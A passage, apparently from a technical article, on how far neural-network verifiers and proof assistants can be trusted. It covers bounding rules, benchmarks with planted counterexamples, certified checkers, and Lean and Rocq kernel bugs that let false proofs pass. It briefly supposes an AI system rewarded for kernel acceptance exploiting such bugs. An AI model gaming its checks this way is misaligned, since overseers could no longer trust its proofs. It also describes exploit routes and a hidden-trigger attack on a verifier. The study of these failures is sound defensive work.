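Linear bounds are not complete either. Suppose x2 is now limited to [0, 0.5], while x1 may still be anywhere in [0, 1]. Then x2 − x1 lies in [−1, 0.5], and the upper formula is v2 ≤ (x2 − x1 + 1)/3. Substituting it gives

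y ≤ 2/3 − (8/3)·x1 − (1/3)·x2,

so the verifier can prove only that y is at most 2/3. The true maximum is 0.5, at the input (0, 0.5). The claim "y is at most 0.6" is true but out of reach.

A verifier can get further by considering separately the inputs for which a neuron is on and those for which it is off:

- If x2 − x1 ≥ 0, then v2 = x2 − x1 and y = x2 − 4·x1, which is at most 0.5.
- If x2 − x1 ≤ 0, then v2 = 0 and y = −2·x1 − x2, which is at most 0.

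Both cases give y ≤ 0.5, which proves the claim. ReLU is linear within each case, so the verifier doesn't need the relaxation for v2.

When a verifier splits the inputs into cases, the soundness proof must also show that every input falls into at least one case. Here this is true because every real number is at least 0 or at most 0. Inputs with x1 = x2 fall into both cases, which is harmless. But if a programming error made the verifier skip the first case, it would report that y is never positive. That would be false at (0, 0.5), even though the verifier's analysis of the second case would be correct.

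Desmartin and colleagues proved this coverage property in the proof assistant Imandra. Their lemma is that any solution to a set of constraints that includes v = ReLU(z) also satisfies the constraints of the "on" case or the "off" case. Imandra found the proof automatically.

A verifier may split again inside each case, which produces a tree of cases. The soundness proof uses induction on this tree. At each leaf, the bounds establish the claim for the inputs in that case. At each split, the claim holds for all the inputs being considered because it holds in both cases and every input falls into at least one of them.

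If the signs of k neurons are uncertain, there can be up to 2^k cases, so verifiers split only when necessary. In the toy network, v1 never needs a split because its sum cannot be negative. Marabou first looks for a violation while ignoring the ReLU constraints. If there is none, there is none with the constraints either. If it finds one whose values obey the ReLU constraints, that violation is a real counterexample. Marabou splits only if the values break those constraints. A verifier that can split on every uncertain neuron and solve the remaining linear problems exactly is complete as well as sound, given enough time.

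### Proving bounding rules automatically

A new activation function needs a new bounding rule, and the rule needs a proof. Programmers also alter existing rules to make them faster, and the original proof on paper may not cover the altered version. Singh and colleagues built a program called ProveSound to check such rules automatically.

The user describes the verifier's method in a small language called ConstraintFlow. The description has three parts:

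- the data stored for each neuron, and what must be true of them (for DeepPoly, that the neuron's value lies between its two numbers and between its two formulas),
- a bounding rule for each operation,
- the order in which the verifier visits the neurons.

For DeepPoly with weighted sums and ReLU, this takes 20 lines.

ProveSound then checks the inductive step for each rule. It sets up a small piece of a network containing the neuron, its inputs and any other neurons the rule refers to. All the values, limits and coefficients in this piece are unknowns. ProveSound uses Z3, an automatic solver for logical and arithmetical constraints, to search for a case where the stored bounds are correct for the earlier neurons but the new bounds are wrong. For the upper formula above, Z3 searches for real numbers l, z and u with l < 0 < u and l ≤ z ≤ u for which max(z, 0) is greater than u·(z − l)/(u −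 l). If no such numbers exist, the rule is sound. Otherwise, Z3 returns them as a counterexample.

Back-substitution is harder to check because it is a loop whose number of repetitions depends on the network. The user has to supply an invariant, a statement that stays true throughout the loop. For an upper limit, the invariant is that the current expression is at least as large as the neuron's value. ProveSound checks that the invariant is true at the start and that each replacement keeps it true. A sound rule may fail this check if the user's invariant is too weak. Singh and colleagues prove that their method is complete for rules without such loops or calls to outside solvers, so it can in principle confirm every sound rule of this kind within its size limits.

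The main theorem covers networks with any number of layers and any pattern of connections, but it limits the size of each layer. In the main experiments, a weighted sum could have at most 2,048 inputs. Further tests went up to 8,192, which allows more than 64 million weights in a layer. The pen-and-paper proof given earlier holds for weighted sums with any number of inputs.

Singh and colleagues tested the rules of several existing verifiers, including interval propagation and DeepPoly, whose description also covers CROWN. They also inserted random mistakes into the rules to see whether ProveSound would find them. The table gives some of the times in seconds. Max pooling returns the largest value in a group, which here contains at most 10 values.

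| Operation | Intervals: proof | Intervals: finding a mistake | DeepPoly/CROWN: proof | DeepPoly/CROWN: finding a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.07 |
| Weighted sum | 541 | 184 | 890 | 10 |
| Max pooling | 4 | 0.3 | 197 | 1,396 |

The longest of these proofs took about 15 minutes, and a user has to prove each rule only once, however many networks the verifier later handles.

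ProveSound caught the inserted mistakes. Some replaced an operation with a similar one, such as + with − or max with min. Others swapped one stored bound for another, called the wrong function, or confused a neuron with its input. The faulty rule for x2 − x1 above is an example of swapped bounds, because it uses the wrong end of an interval. These mistakes are plausible, but a program generated them, so the experiment doesn't show how often experts' own rules are unsound.

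ProveSound does not check rules for sigmoid, the function 1/(1 + e^(−x)), or for the related function tanh, because there may be no general procedure that settles the questions involved. The sigmoid rule in Singh and colleagues' appendix is unsound as printed, because it gives the derivative of sigmoid as 1 − sigmoid(x) instead of sigmoid(x)·(1 − sigmoid(x)). For inputs between −2 and 0, the resulting lower bound rises with slope 0.5 from about 0.12 at −2 to about 1.12 at 0, although sigmoid(0) is only 0.5. This may be a misprint, but ProveSound finds errors of this kind in the rules it can check.

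There is a larger gap between the rules and the verifier that people run. Singh and colleagues chose not to verify libraries such as auto_LiRPA and ERAN directly, because these are large programs written in general-purpose languages, whose features, such as pointer arithmetic, make proofs difficult. ProveSound can show that the mathematics of DeepPoly is sound, but the library's code may still contain an error, such as a minus sign in place of a plus. Confidence in the rules themselves also depends on the correctness of Z3, the program that prepares its queries, and the proof of the main theorem, which Singh and colleagues wrote by hand.

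*Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (Gu, Singh and Singh, 2025) uses ProveSound to check rules written by language models. If a proposed rule is unsound, the model receives a counterexample and a score for how far the rule is from being sound, and tries again. The system accepts only rules that pass the check, so nobody has to trust the model. In one example, Llama 4 Maverick produced a DeepPoly rule for HardSigmoid, an approximation to sigmoid made of straight lines. Gu and colleagues write that the literature contained no sound rule of this kind, though Singh and colleagues had already reported verifying one.

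Gu and colleagues' system also includes a compiler that turns ConstraintFlow rules into running code, so programmers do not have to write each rule a second time. The compiler becomes part of the trusted base unless someone proves it correct.

### The statement that a successful run establishes

The soundness theorem for a verifier covers every network built from operations that have sound bounding rules. A single run gives a theorem about one network and one specification. For the toy network, it is:

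For all real numbers x1 and x2 in [0, 1], the real number y defined by the three equations is not in [4, 5].

The proofs of the bounding rules use exact arithmetic, so the theorem does not directly cover a program that rounds its results.

It also doesn't cover any input outside the square, even a safe one such as (0, 2), where the output is 2. To cover that input, an engineer could run the verifier again with both inputs in [0, 2]. Intervals would then give [−6, 4] for y, which touches the forbidden range, so the verifier would answer "unknown". Linear bounds would give y ≤ 2 − 3·x1, which is at most 2, so the verifier could answer "holds". No sound verifier can answer "holds" for a square that contains (0, 4), because the output there is 4.

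## Machine-checked proofs for verifiers and their certificates

A proof on paper covers a verifier's rules, but the result also depends on the code that applies them. That code is long, and some of the best-known verifiers have returned "holds" for networks that violated their specifications. Researchers have tried to rule out such errors by proving the correctness of either a small certificate checker or the whole certifying program.

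### Wrong answers from verifiers

A wrong "holds" verdict is discovered only if someone finds a counterexample, and people often use verifiers where a search has found none. One benchmark at the 2023 VNN-COMP contest consisted of vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small patches. No tool found a violation in any instance, and the verifier Marabou returned "holds" for all of them. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that these results were unsound because of problems with an external solver.

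Zhou and colleagues trained networks with planted counterexamples to test verifiers against known answers. For each network, they drew 20 random inputs and gave each a random label. For 10 of these, they also chose a second input near the edge of the permitted region and trained the network to misclassify it. The other 10 had no planted counterexample, so that developers could not assume the right answer was always "violated".

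The planted inputs had to be hard to find. Many verifiers begin with a quick search for violations, and if that search succeeds they never reach the stage where they try to prove anything. Zhou and colleagues therefore also trained each network to classify correctly the nearby inputs that an attack program proposed. The two aims conflict, because the network has to be wrong at one point and right almost everywhere around it. Two measures helped:

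- They stopped rewarding the network for misclassifying the planted input once the wrong class led by a small margin.
- They trained on up to 300 recent attack inputs for each example instead of only the latest one. In the networks they tested without this measure, no counterexample stayed hidden.

They then ran a stronger attack, with 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each, and discarded every planted counterexample it found. This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 small networks. In two of the networks, they measured how far the counterexamples lay from an input that the network classifies correctly, and the average distance was less than 0.001.

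Three verifiers returned "holds" for some of these instances. The table gives the number of wrong answers. Where there are two numbers, the first is for a version that splits on neurons and the second for a version that splits on inputs.

| Network | Hidden counterexamples | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | Marabou, 2023 version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pooling, ε = 0.2 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 0 |
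| Average pooling, ε = 0.5 | 9 | 9 and 6 | 9 and 3 | 0 |
| Tanh, ε = 0.2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Vision transformer, smaller input | 10 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Vision transformer, larger input | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The errors on average pooling came from auto_LiRPA, a library that computes bounds for both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. Average pooling replaces each small window of values with its average, then moves the window along by a fixed step. The library treated the step as equal to the window's width, and returned wrong bounds without a warning when it was not. Its developers fixed the error after Zhou and colleagues sent them the test cases. Comparing the two verifiers' answers would not have revealed the error, because both relied on the same code. Marabou's developers suspect a problem in how their program works with the commercial solver Gurobi, but the exact cause is unknown.

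PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave no wrong answers. But on the average-pooling networks, they had little opportunity to be wrong because they failed to prove any of the instances without planted counterexamples.

The benchmark also misses many errors. Zhou and colleagues deliberately broke α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT and ran them on four of the networks. When they shrank the verifiers' bounds, the first wrong "holds" appeared only at a reduction of 26% to 50%, depending on the network. When they made the verifiers discard cases at random at each split, the first wrong answer appeared only when the share discarded reached 38% to 45%.

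The VNN-COMP contest has since used a benchmark of this kind. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), every instance in it has a counterexample, so a "holds" answer probably indicates a bug. For most other benchmarks, the organisers do not know the right answers in advance. They count "holds" as wrong only if another tool produces a valid counterexample, so an error that all the tools share goes unnoticed.

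In the main track of the 2026 contest, Ladner and colleagues list incorrect results for 8 of the 13 tools. Agate, an early and unfinished tool, had 955, NeuralSAT had 94 and nnenum had 58. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had 1 and solved 3,164 instances. These totals also include claims of a violation without a valid counterexample, so they do not show how many "holds" answers were wrong. The organisers' long-term goal is to require a proof with every "holds" answer.

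Rounding inside a verifier can cause wrong answers too. Computers usually store numbers to about 16 significant digits, so (10^17 + 1) − 10^17 comes out as 0 instead of 1. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) used rounding errors to design networks that a complete verifier judged far more robust than they were. The verifier's method was sound in exact arithmetic, but the program did not use exact arithmetic. The researchers could also add a hidden trigger to an existing network without changing the verifier's answer. Small changes to the weights defeated this attack, but the researchers expected that others were possible.

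### Certificates for linear problems

A certificate checker can avoid both kinds of error if it is small enough to prove correct and uses exact arithmetic. Marabou's certificates suit this approach because checking them mostly consists of adding and multiplying numbers.

Marabou first turns a network and its specification into a list of equations and bounds. For each ReLU neuron it uses one variable for the weighted sum, z, and another for the neuron's value, v. The toy network gives three equations:

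2·x1 + x2 − z1 = 0

x2 − x1 − z2 = 0

−v1 + 2·v2 − y = 0

As before, the bounds are [0, 1] for x1 and x2, [4, 5] for y and, from interval propagation, [0, 3] for v1 and [0, 1] for v2. The query also contains the two ReLU conditions, v1 = ReLU(z1) and v2 = ReLU(z2).

Without the ReLU conditions, this is a linear problem, and Marabou solves it with the simplex method, a standard algorithm for such problems. If there is no solution, Marabou outputs one number, or weight, for each equation. For the toy query the weights can be (0, 0, 1), which means that the checker ignores the first two equations and takes the third once. The left side is then

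−v1 + 2·v2 − y.

Within the bounds, v1 is at least 0, v2 is at most 1 and y is at least 4. The expression is therefore at most 0 + 2 − 4 = −2, but the third equation requires it to be 0. No values satisfy both the bounds and the equation, so the toy network never produces an output in [4, 5].

This is an application of the Farkas lemma, a classical theorem about linear equations and inequalities. In the form that Marabou uses, it considers a list of equations whose right sides are all 0, together with a lower and an upper bound for each variable. Exactly one of these is true:

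- Some values within the bounds satisfy all the equations.
- There are weights for which the weighted sum of the left sides is negative for all values within the bounds.

Soundness requires only that a solution and suitable weights cannot both exist. This holds because every left side is 0 at a solution, so any weighted sum of them is also 0 and cannot be negative. The converse, that suitable weights exist whenever there is no solution, guarantees that there is a certificate for Marabou to find. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, showed how to extract the weights from the simplex method's calculations.

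Checking the weights is much easier than finding them. The checker adds up the coefficients of each variable, computes the resulting expression's upper limit with the interval rule for weighted sums, and tests whether that limit is below 0. This check doesn't depend on how Marabou found the weights, so errors in the simplex code can't make the checker accept a false claim about the query.

### The tree of ReLU cases

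The toy query has no solution even without its ReLU conditions. Other queries have solutions when those conditions are dropped, and Marabou then has to split them into cases. Suppose again that x2 lies in [0, 0.5] and the claim is that y is at most 0.6. To look for a violation, Marabou requires y to be at least 0.6. Without the ReLU conditions, x1 = 0, x2 = 0, v1 = 0, v2 = 0.5 and y = 1 solve the linear problem. The real network gives v2 = 0 at that input, so this solution is not a counterexample. But because it exists, no list of weights can rule out the whole query at once.

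For splitting, Marabou adds a variable for the gap between a neuron's value and its sum, a = v − z. The gap is never negative, and it is 0 when the neuron is on. This adds two equations:

v1 − z1 − a1 = 0

v2 − z2 − a2 = 0

A split on the second neuron then changes only the bounds:

- In the "off" case, z2 is at most 0 and v2 is 0.
- In the "on" case, z2 is at least 0 and a2 is 0.

The certificate for this query is a tree with the split at its root and a list of five weights for each case. In the "off" case, the weights (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) are enough. They again give −v1 + 2·v2 − y, which is at most −0.6 because v2 is 0 and y is at least 0.6.

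In the "on" case, the weights (−1, 2, 1, 1, −2) work. When the checker adds up the weighted equations, the variables z1, z2, v1 and v2 cancel and leave

x2 − 4·x1 + 2·a2 − a1 − y.

Here x2 is at most 0.5, x1 and a1 are at least 0, a2 is 0 and y is at least 0.6. The expression is therefore at most 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1. Both cases are impossible, which proves the claim.

Larger certificates have more splits, but the checker handles each split the same way. It confirms that the split concerns a ReLU condition in the query, computes the bounds for the two cases and continues with each. It also accepts splits that divide one variable's range in two. At each leaf of the tree, it checks the weights. The checker does not choose which neuron to split on, although much of Marabou's code deals with that choice.

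### The checker proved in Imandra

The first checker for these certificates was a C++ program that used rounded arithmetic and had no soundness proof. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues wrote a new checker and proved it sound in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*. Imandra is both a programming language and a proof assistant, so their theorem applies to the same program they run. It also computes with unlimited precision, so the checker doesn't round.

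The proof is an induction on the tree of cases, like the one in the previous section. It uses the Farkas lemma at the end of each branch, and at each split it uses the lemma that the two cases cover every solution. Imandra found many of the smaller steps automatically, but Desmartin and colleagues had to supply intermediate lemmas and tell it how to carry out the induction. Their proof of the Farkas lemma takes nearly 200 lines, including the intermediate lemmas.

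In words, the theorem is as follows. Take any list of equations, bounds and ReLU conditions, any certificate tree, and any list of real numbers with one number for each variable. Suppose that

- the equations, the bounds and the list of numbers have matching lengths,
- every ReLU split in the tree concerns a ReLU condition that the query contains, along with the equation for its gap, and
- the checker accepts the tree.

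Then the numbers violate at least one of the equations, bounds or ReLU conditions. This is true of every list of numbers, so the query has no solution.

The printed article also contains an error that the machine-checked version avoids. The printed lemma about ReLU splits requires z ≤ 0 in both the "on" and "off" cases. This makes the lemma false, because a neuron with z = 1 would fit neither case. The code does not set this limit in the "on" case.

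The theorem is about the query, which represents the trained network only through its equations. If a program that prepares the query writes 2·x1 − x2 in place of 2·x1 + x2, the checker may correctly accept a certificate for the wrong network. A misreading of the network file, such as auto_LiRPA's assumption about average pooling, could also go undetected. Desmartin and colleagues plan to connect the checker to a specification language through a translator that is itself proved correct.

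The bounds on the inner variables are also part of the query. Suppose an error in interval propagation puts v2 in [0, 0] for the toy network, as the faulty rule in the previous section did. Marabou then searches for an output between 0.5 and 5. The weights (0, 0, 1) give −v1 + 2·v2 − y, which is at most −0.5, so the checker correctly accepts that nothing satisfies the query with those bounds. But the real network outputs 1 at (0, 1). A complete argument therefore needs a proof that the starting bounds are correct.

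In an earlier preprint, Desmartin and colleagues proved the Farkas lemma and the coverage of ReLU splits separately, and they left the theorem about the complete checker for later. The preprint did include proofs of eight rules that Marabou uses to tighten a bound after a different bound has changed. For example, if v = ReLU(z) and v is at most a, then z is at most a, because z is never greater than ReLU(z).

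The later theorem covers a checker without these tightening rules. Desmartin and colleagues also programmed the rules in Imandra, but they have not proved that the checker remains sound with them. They switched the rules off in Marabou for their experiments, which is a practical limitation because Marabou needs them for larger problems.

The experiments used two small networks, one that predicts collisions between vehicles and one that steers a robot. Desmartin and colleagues included only certificates smaller than 5 megabytes. The times in the table are averages per query.

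| | Collision network | Robot network |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU neurons | 137 | 32 |
| Certificates checked | 276 | 180 |
| Marabou's search | 5.40 s | 5.62 s |
| C++ checker | 0.003 s | 0.03 s |
| Imandra checker | 24.64 s | 26.72 s |

The Imandra checker took nearly five times as long as Marabou's original search. It was about 8,000 times slower than the C++ checker on the collision network and about 900 times slower on the robot network. The preprint reported a similar gap on 90 robot queries, where Imandra took about 106 seconds and the C++ checker took 0.05 seconds. Desmartin and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to exact arithmetic and to their use of lists, which are convenient in proofs but slow to search. They expect better data structures to help.

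Both checkers accepted every certificate, so the experiment revealed no errors in Marabou or in the C++ program. It could not have caught errors like those Marabou made in 2023, which involved tanh networks and vision transformers. These networks contain operations that are not piecewise linear, and Marabou does not produce certificates for such operations.

### Proving the certifying program itself

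Certificates have to be checked again for every query. The alternative is to prove a certifying program correct once, which is realistic if its method is simple enough.

In *Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks for Classification in Isabelle/HOL*, Brucker and Stell (2023) had already defined networks as mathematical objects in the proof assistant Isabelle. Their prototype imports networks trained with TensorFlow, and they demonstrated it on a network that recognises digits on a dot-matrix display. A theorem proved this way is directly about the imported network, as in TorchLean, but the proof assistant has to do the reasoning for each network.

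In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) formally verified a program that certifies the robustness of individual outputs. They wrote it in Dafny, a language in which programmers specify what each procedure must achieve. Dafny uses an automatic solver to check that the code meets these specifications before the program runs.

The certifier relies on a limit to how quickly a network's output can change. A function has the Lipschitz bound L if moving its input by a straight-line distance d never moves its output by more than L·d. If the toy classifier's output at some input is greater than L·ε, no input within distance ε can bring it down to 0, so the label "positive" cannot change. With more than two classes, the certifier compares the highest score with each of the others and uses a bound on how quickly each difference can change.

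L applies to every pair of inputs, so a program needs to compute it only once for each network. Certifying an output then takes only a few comparisons. If the network assigns different labels to two inputs within ε of each other, neither output can pass the test. A network that returns a label only when its output passes is therefore globally robust, meaning that it never returns different labels for two such inputs.

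### Computing a Lipschitz bound

The certifier finds L by bounding how much each layer can stretch distances and multiplying the bounds. ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so its bound is 1. For a layer of weighted sums, the smallest possible bound is the spectral norm of its weight matrix, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. If one layer stretches distances by at most L1 and the next by at most L2, together they stretch them by at most L1·L2. The bound for the whole network follows by induction over the layers.

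In the toy network, the first matrix has rows (2, 1) and (−1, 1), and its spectral norm is about 2.303. The output layer has weights (−1, 2), and its norm is √5, or about 2.236. Multiplying the two norms gives L ≈ 5.149. At (0, 1) the output is 1, so the certifier can guarantee the label for every ε below 1/5.149, or about 0.194.

The label actually stays the same up to a distance of 1/√17, or about 0.243, where the nearest point with y = 0 lies, so the test is sound but not complete. It loses precision because the direction the first layer stretches most is not the one the output layer responds to most strongly. The earlier limit of 0.2 for this network used a different measure of distance, in which each coordinate could move by ε separately.

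Many programs estimate the spectral norm by power iteration. They start with a vector, multiply it by the matrix and then by the matrix's transpose (the matrix with its rows and columns exchanged), and repeat. The vector usually turns towards the direction that the matrix stretches most. After each round, the program computes how much the matrix stretches the current vector and uses that as its estimate.

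The estimate can be too low but, apart from rounding, never too high, because it is the stretch factor for one direction and the spectral norm is the largest such factor over all directions. If the estimate is too low, L is too small, and the certifier may then approve an output that is not robust.

This can happen even in the toy network. If the iteration starts from the vector (−1, 3), its first two estimates for the first matrix are about 1.304 and 1.313. A program that stops when two successive estimates differ by less than 0.01 would return 1.313, although the correct value is 2.303. It would then compute L ≈ 2.936 and certify the label at (0, 1) for every ε up to 0.34. But the point (0.25, 0.95) is about 0.255 away, and its output is 0.95 − 4·0.25 = −0.05, so it has a different label.

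Tobler and colleagues point out that earlier certifiers often relied on approximations of this kind. They also show that earlier, unverified implementations could be exploited to certify outputs that were not robust.

Their own program uses Gram iteration, which approaches the spectral norm from above. It starts with the square root of the sum of the squared entries in the matrix, which is easier to compute and never smaller than the spectral norm. For the first matrix of the toy network, this is √(4 + 1 + 1 + 1) = √7, or about 2.646.

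To improve the bound, the program multiplies the transpose of the matrix by the matrix. The product's spectral norm is the square of the original matrix's, so the program can compute the same bound for the product and take its square root. In the toy network this gives about 2.360, and repeating the step gives about 2.306. Stopping early can make L too large, so the certifier may reject a robust output, but it cannot approve one that is not robust. A program that approximates the square roots has to round them up.

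### The theorem about the Dafny certifier

The theorem is about a formal model of the network made of weight matrices and ReLU, with exact real numbers. Take any such network, any list of output scores and any distance ε. Suppose that

- the certifier has computed its Lipschitz bounds from this network's weights,
- the scores are exactly the network's output at some input x, and
- the certifier approves the scores for ε.

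Then the network gives every input within distance ε of x the same class as x.

Unlike the Imandra theorem, this one is about the network itself, not a list of equations that could misrepresent it. The weights that the certifier reads still have to match those of the network in use. The second condition is harder to meet than it looks, because the software that runs a network rounds its results, and researchers have since found floating-point counterexamples to verified certifiers.

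The guarantee also depends on Dafny, on the solver that checks its proofs, and on the compiler that turns the certifier into machine code. The Imandra checker likewise depends on Imandra, and proof tools can contain bugs too.

The Imandra checker can confirm any limit on a ReLU network's outputs that Marabou can prove. The Dafny certifier handles only robustness, and for an ordinary network L may be so large that hardly any output passes. It therefore works best when engineers train the network to keep L small.

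## How far the proof checker itself can be trusted

Trust in the theorems about the Imandra checker and the Dafny certifier depends on the programs that checked their proofs. The seL4 project considers errors in such programs much less likely to cause trouble than its other assumptions. But in 2026, people working with AI models repeatedly got two leading proof assistants, Lean and Rocq, to accept false statements.

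### What a machine check adds and what it assumes

A proof on paper relies on its readers to notice mistakes, and they sometimes miss them, as they did with the false lemma about ReLU splits that appeared in print but not in the machine-checked version. Some proofs are now so long that only a program can check them. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous open problem, in about 17 million lines of Lean code. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the non-profit that develops Lean ran its checker on the code and declared "full confidence" in the result.

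Anyone who accepts a machine-checked theorem about the toy network still has to trust several things:

- the kernel, which checks the inferences,
- the compiler that turned the kernel into machine code, the runtime (the supporting code that manages memory while a program runs) and the processor,
- the axioms that the proof uses,
- their own reading of the theorem's statement.

Lean can print the axioms that any theorem depends on. Three standard ones are harmless, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*. An unfinished proof shows up in the list as an additional axiom, as does any assumption the author declared as one. If an engineer declares as an axiom that every sensor reading lies in the unit square, Lean will accept theorems that follow from it, and a reader can see the assumption in the printed list.

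No program can check whether a reader has understood a theorem's statement. Lean lets libraries define new notation, so an imported file could change what a familiar symbol means. The kernel would then correctly check a different theorem from the one the reader had in mind.

### The small-kernel design

Most proof assistants keep the kernel small so that people can examine it closely. Paulson (2017), in *Computational Logic*, traces this design to Robin Milner's LCF system, where users could write programs to construct proofs without risking correctness.

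LCF achieves this by giving theorems a data type of their own. Only the kernel's functions can produce a value of that type, and each function applies one rule of inference. For the proof system described earlier, one function would take the theorems A and A → B and return the theorem B. Another would take A and return ∀x A, but only if x is not free in any premise. A user's program can search for a proof in any way, but it can obtain a theorem only by calling the kernel's functions.

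Lean's kernel checks a complete proof written out as data, so users can export the proof and run a different checker on it, perhaps one that other people wrote in another programming language.

A small kernel can still contain mistakes. *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on the blog Machine Logic, reports that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants. It is possible to prove a kernel correct, and *Computational Reflection, Theorem Provers and Verification* (Myreen, 2019) describes such a proof for a prover called Milawa. Milawa's kernel has about 2,000 lines of Lisp code and runs on a Lisp system of about 7,000 machine instructions. The proof connects the meaning of Milawa's formulas to the behaviour of those instructions. It assumes that the actual chip matches a formal model of the processor.

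### Kernel bugs in Lean and Rocq

In the proof assistants Lean and Rocq, False is a statement that has no valid proof and from which every other statement follows. A proof assistant that accepts a proof of False is therefore unsound. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model made by Anthropic, found seven proofs of False in Rocq with a researcher guiding it.

A proof of False may come from a flaw in the logic or a flaw in the program. If a rule of the logic is unsound, as generalisation would be without its condition on free variables, every faithful implementation has the same problem and the logic has to change. If the rule is sound but the program omits a test the rule requires, adding the test fixes the program.

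The two Lean bugs that became public in July 2026 were flaws in the program. Patrick Hulin found one of them with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The kernel rejected free variables in theorems and ordinary definitions but did not check for them in definitions marked "opaque". An attacker could use the bug only by running a program inside the same process as the kernel. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* notes that such a program could already make Lean accept bad proofs in cruder ways.

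A "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture revealed the other bug. The conjecture says that if you start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Ramana Kumar produced the disproof with AI assistance and published it on 25 July. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, writes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* that the developers had a fix within an hour of Gopinathan's report.

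The error was in how the kernel checked definitions of data types. A programmer might define a tree as a node with a list of smaller trees, which puts the new type inside an existing one, "list". The kernel handles such a nested definition by building an auxiliary type and checking that. Some types have a parameter that none of their components uses. When the kernel built the auxiliary type, it dropped any expression supplied for such a parameter, so it never checked that expression. Kumar's proof put an invalid expression there. Lean's usual input routines would have caught it, but a program can send a definition straight to the kernel. De Moura describes the problem as an implementation bug, not a flaw in Lean's theory.

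Nanoda did check the expression that Lean's kernel never checked, but the version that accepted the disproof had an unrelated bug, which its developers had fixed a week earlier. When an expression extracted a component from a structure, that old version did not confirm the name of the type, so it wrongly accepted this one. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but he cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

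The developers then searched the kernel for similar problems. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* lists five soundness bugs, including the two from July, and a sixth possible one. *Lean 4.33.1 (2026-08-21)* urged all users to upgrade again. That version rejects another class of malformed definitions, some of which could also go undetected in the parameters of nested types.

In September, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported three more routes to False, which he had found with the company's internal models. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)* explains how each of them worked:

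- **A test that returned "no" when it could not decide.** Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal. If users could extract data from proofs, one proof that some number exists might yield 0 and another might yield 1, and then 0 would equal 1. The kernel therefore limits what users can extract from a proof. But when it could not tell whether an expression was a proof, it answered that it was not, and the limit did not apply.
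- **Answers that depended on earlier questions.** The kernel often has to decide whether two expressions are equal by definition. Its test is sound but incomplete, so it may confirm that a equals b and b equals c but fail to confirm that a equals c. To save time, the kernel stored its answers and combined them, so its answer about a and c depended on what it had tested before. An attacker could use this to make the kernel generate a rule that did not fit its own type.
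- **A counter that overflowed.** Lean's runtime counts the references to each object so that it knows when to free the memory. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could push a counter past its 32-bit limit. The runtime would then free memory that was still in use, and the attacker could turn this into a proof of False.

The last of these was not in the kernel's own code, but the kernel runs on the same runtime. The developers also stopped supporting old versions of GMP, a library for arithmetic with large numbers, because errors in those versions could produce unsound results in rare cases.

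All three of Selsam's routes need specially constructed input, so an engineer writing an ordinary proof about a network is unlikely to hit one by accident. But the Lean Language Reference tells users to treat unreviewed AI-generated proofs as possibly malicious. An AI system that is rewarded whenever the kernel accepts its proof could find and use such a bug without anyone intending an attack. In Brossard (2026), *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, de Moura predicts that "this is going to keep happening."

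### Failures outside the kernel

The kernel evaluates expressions by applying their definitions step by step, which is slow. Lean therefore has an option called native evaluation, which compiles an expression to machine code, runs it and accepts the result as correct. This is tempting for neural networks because checking their bounds takes a lot of arithmetic, which is also why the Imandra checker was so slow.

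Native evaluation is safe only if the compiled code always agrees with the logical definition. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in September 2026, describes a case where they disagreed. The company's researchers used Lean to extract one byte from a text, starting at an enormous position far beyond its end. The logical definition gives the empty text, but the compiled code returned the whole text. Together, the two results proved that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and Fermat's Last Theorem followed from this contradiction in a few lines.

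The kernel had worked as designed. The proof relied on an additional axiom that the compiled result is correct. This axiom appeared in Lean's printed list of axioms, so anyone who read the list could see that the proof depended on the compiler.

Lean's list of the axioms a proof uses has been wrong before, though. Carneiro (2023), in *soundness bug*, wrote a function that requests a random byte from the operating system and returns "true" or "false" based on the byte. Lean ran the function twice, once to check that the result was "false" and once to check that it was "true". On about one attempt in four, both checks succeeded, which gave a proof of False with no axioms in the list. Carneiro suggested making the trusted step an axiom so that it would appear in the list.

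Errors can also lie in parts of a program that no theorem covers. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a data compression program, and proved in Lean that compressing and then decompressing any file smaller than one gigabyte gives back the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes a test in which the AI model Claude was asked to find faults in lean-zip. The theorems and documentation had been removed so that Claude would not know the code was verified. Claude ran the program more than 105 million times on automatically generated input over about 19 hours.

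It found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two bugs elsewhere:

- The part of lean-zip that reads archive files had no theorems at all. It believed whatever size the file gave for its contents, so a file of 156 bytes could claim a size of several exabytes and make the program run out of memory.
- The Lean runtime added 24 to the requested size when it reserved memory for an array. For a size near the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wrapped around to a small number. The runtime reserved about 23 bytes, and the program could then write far more data into them.

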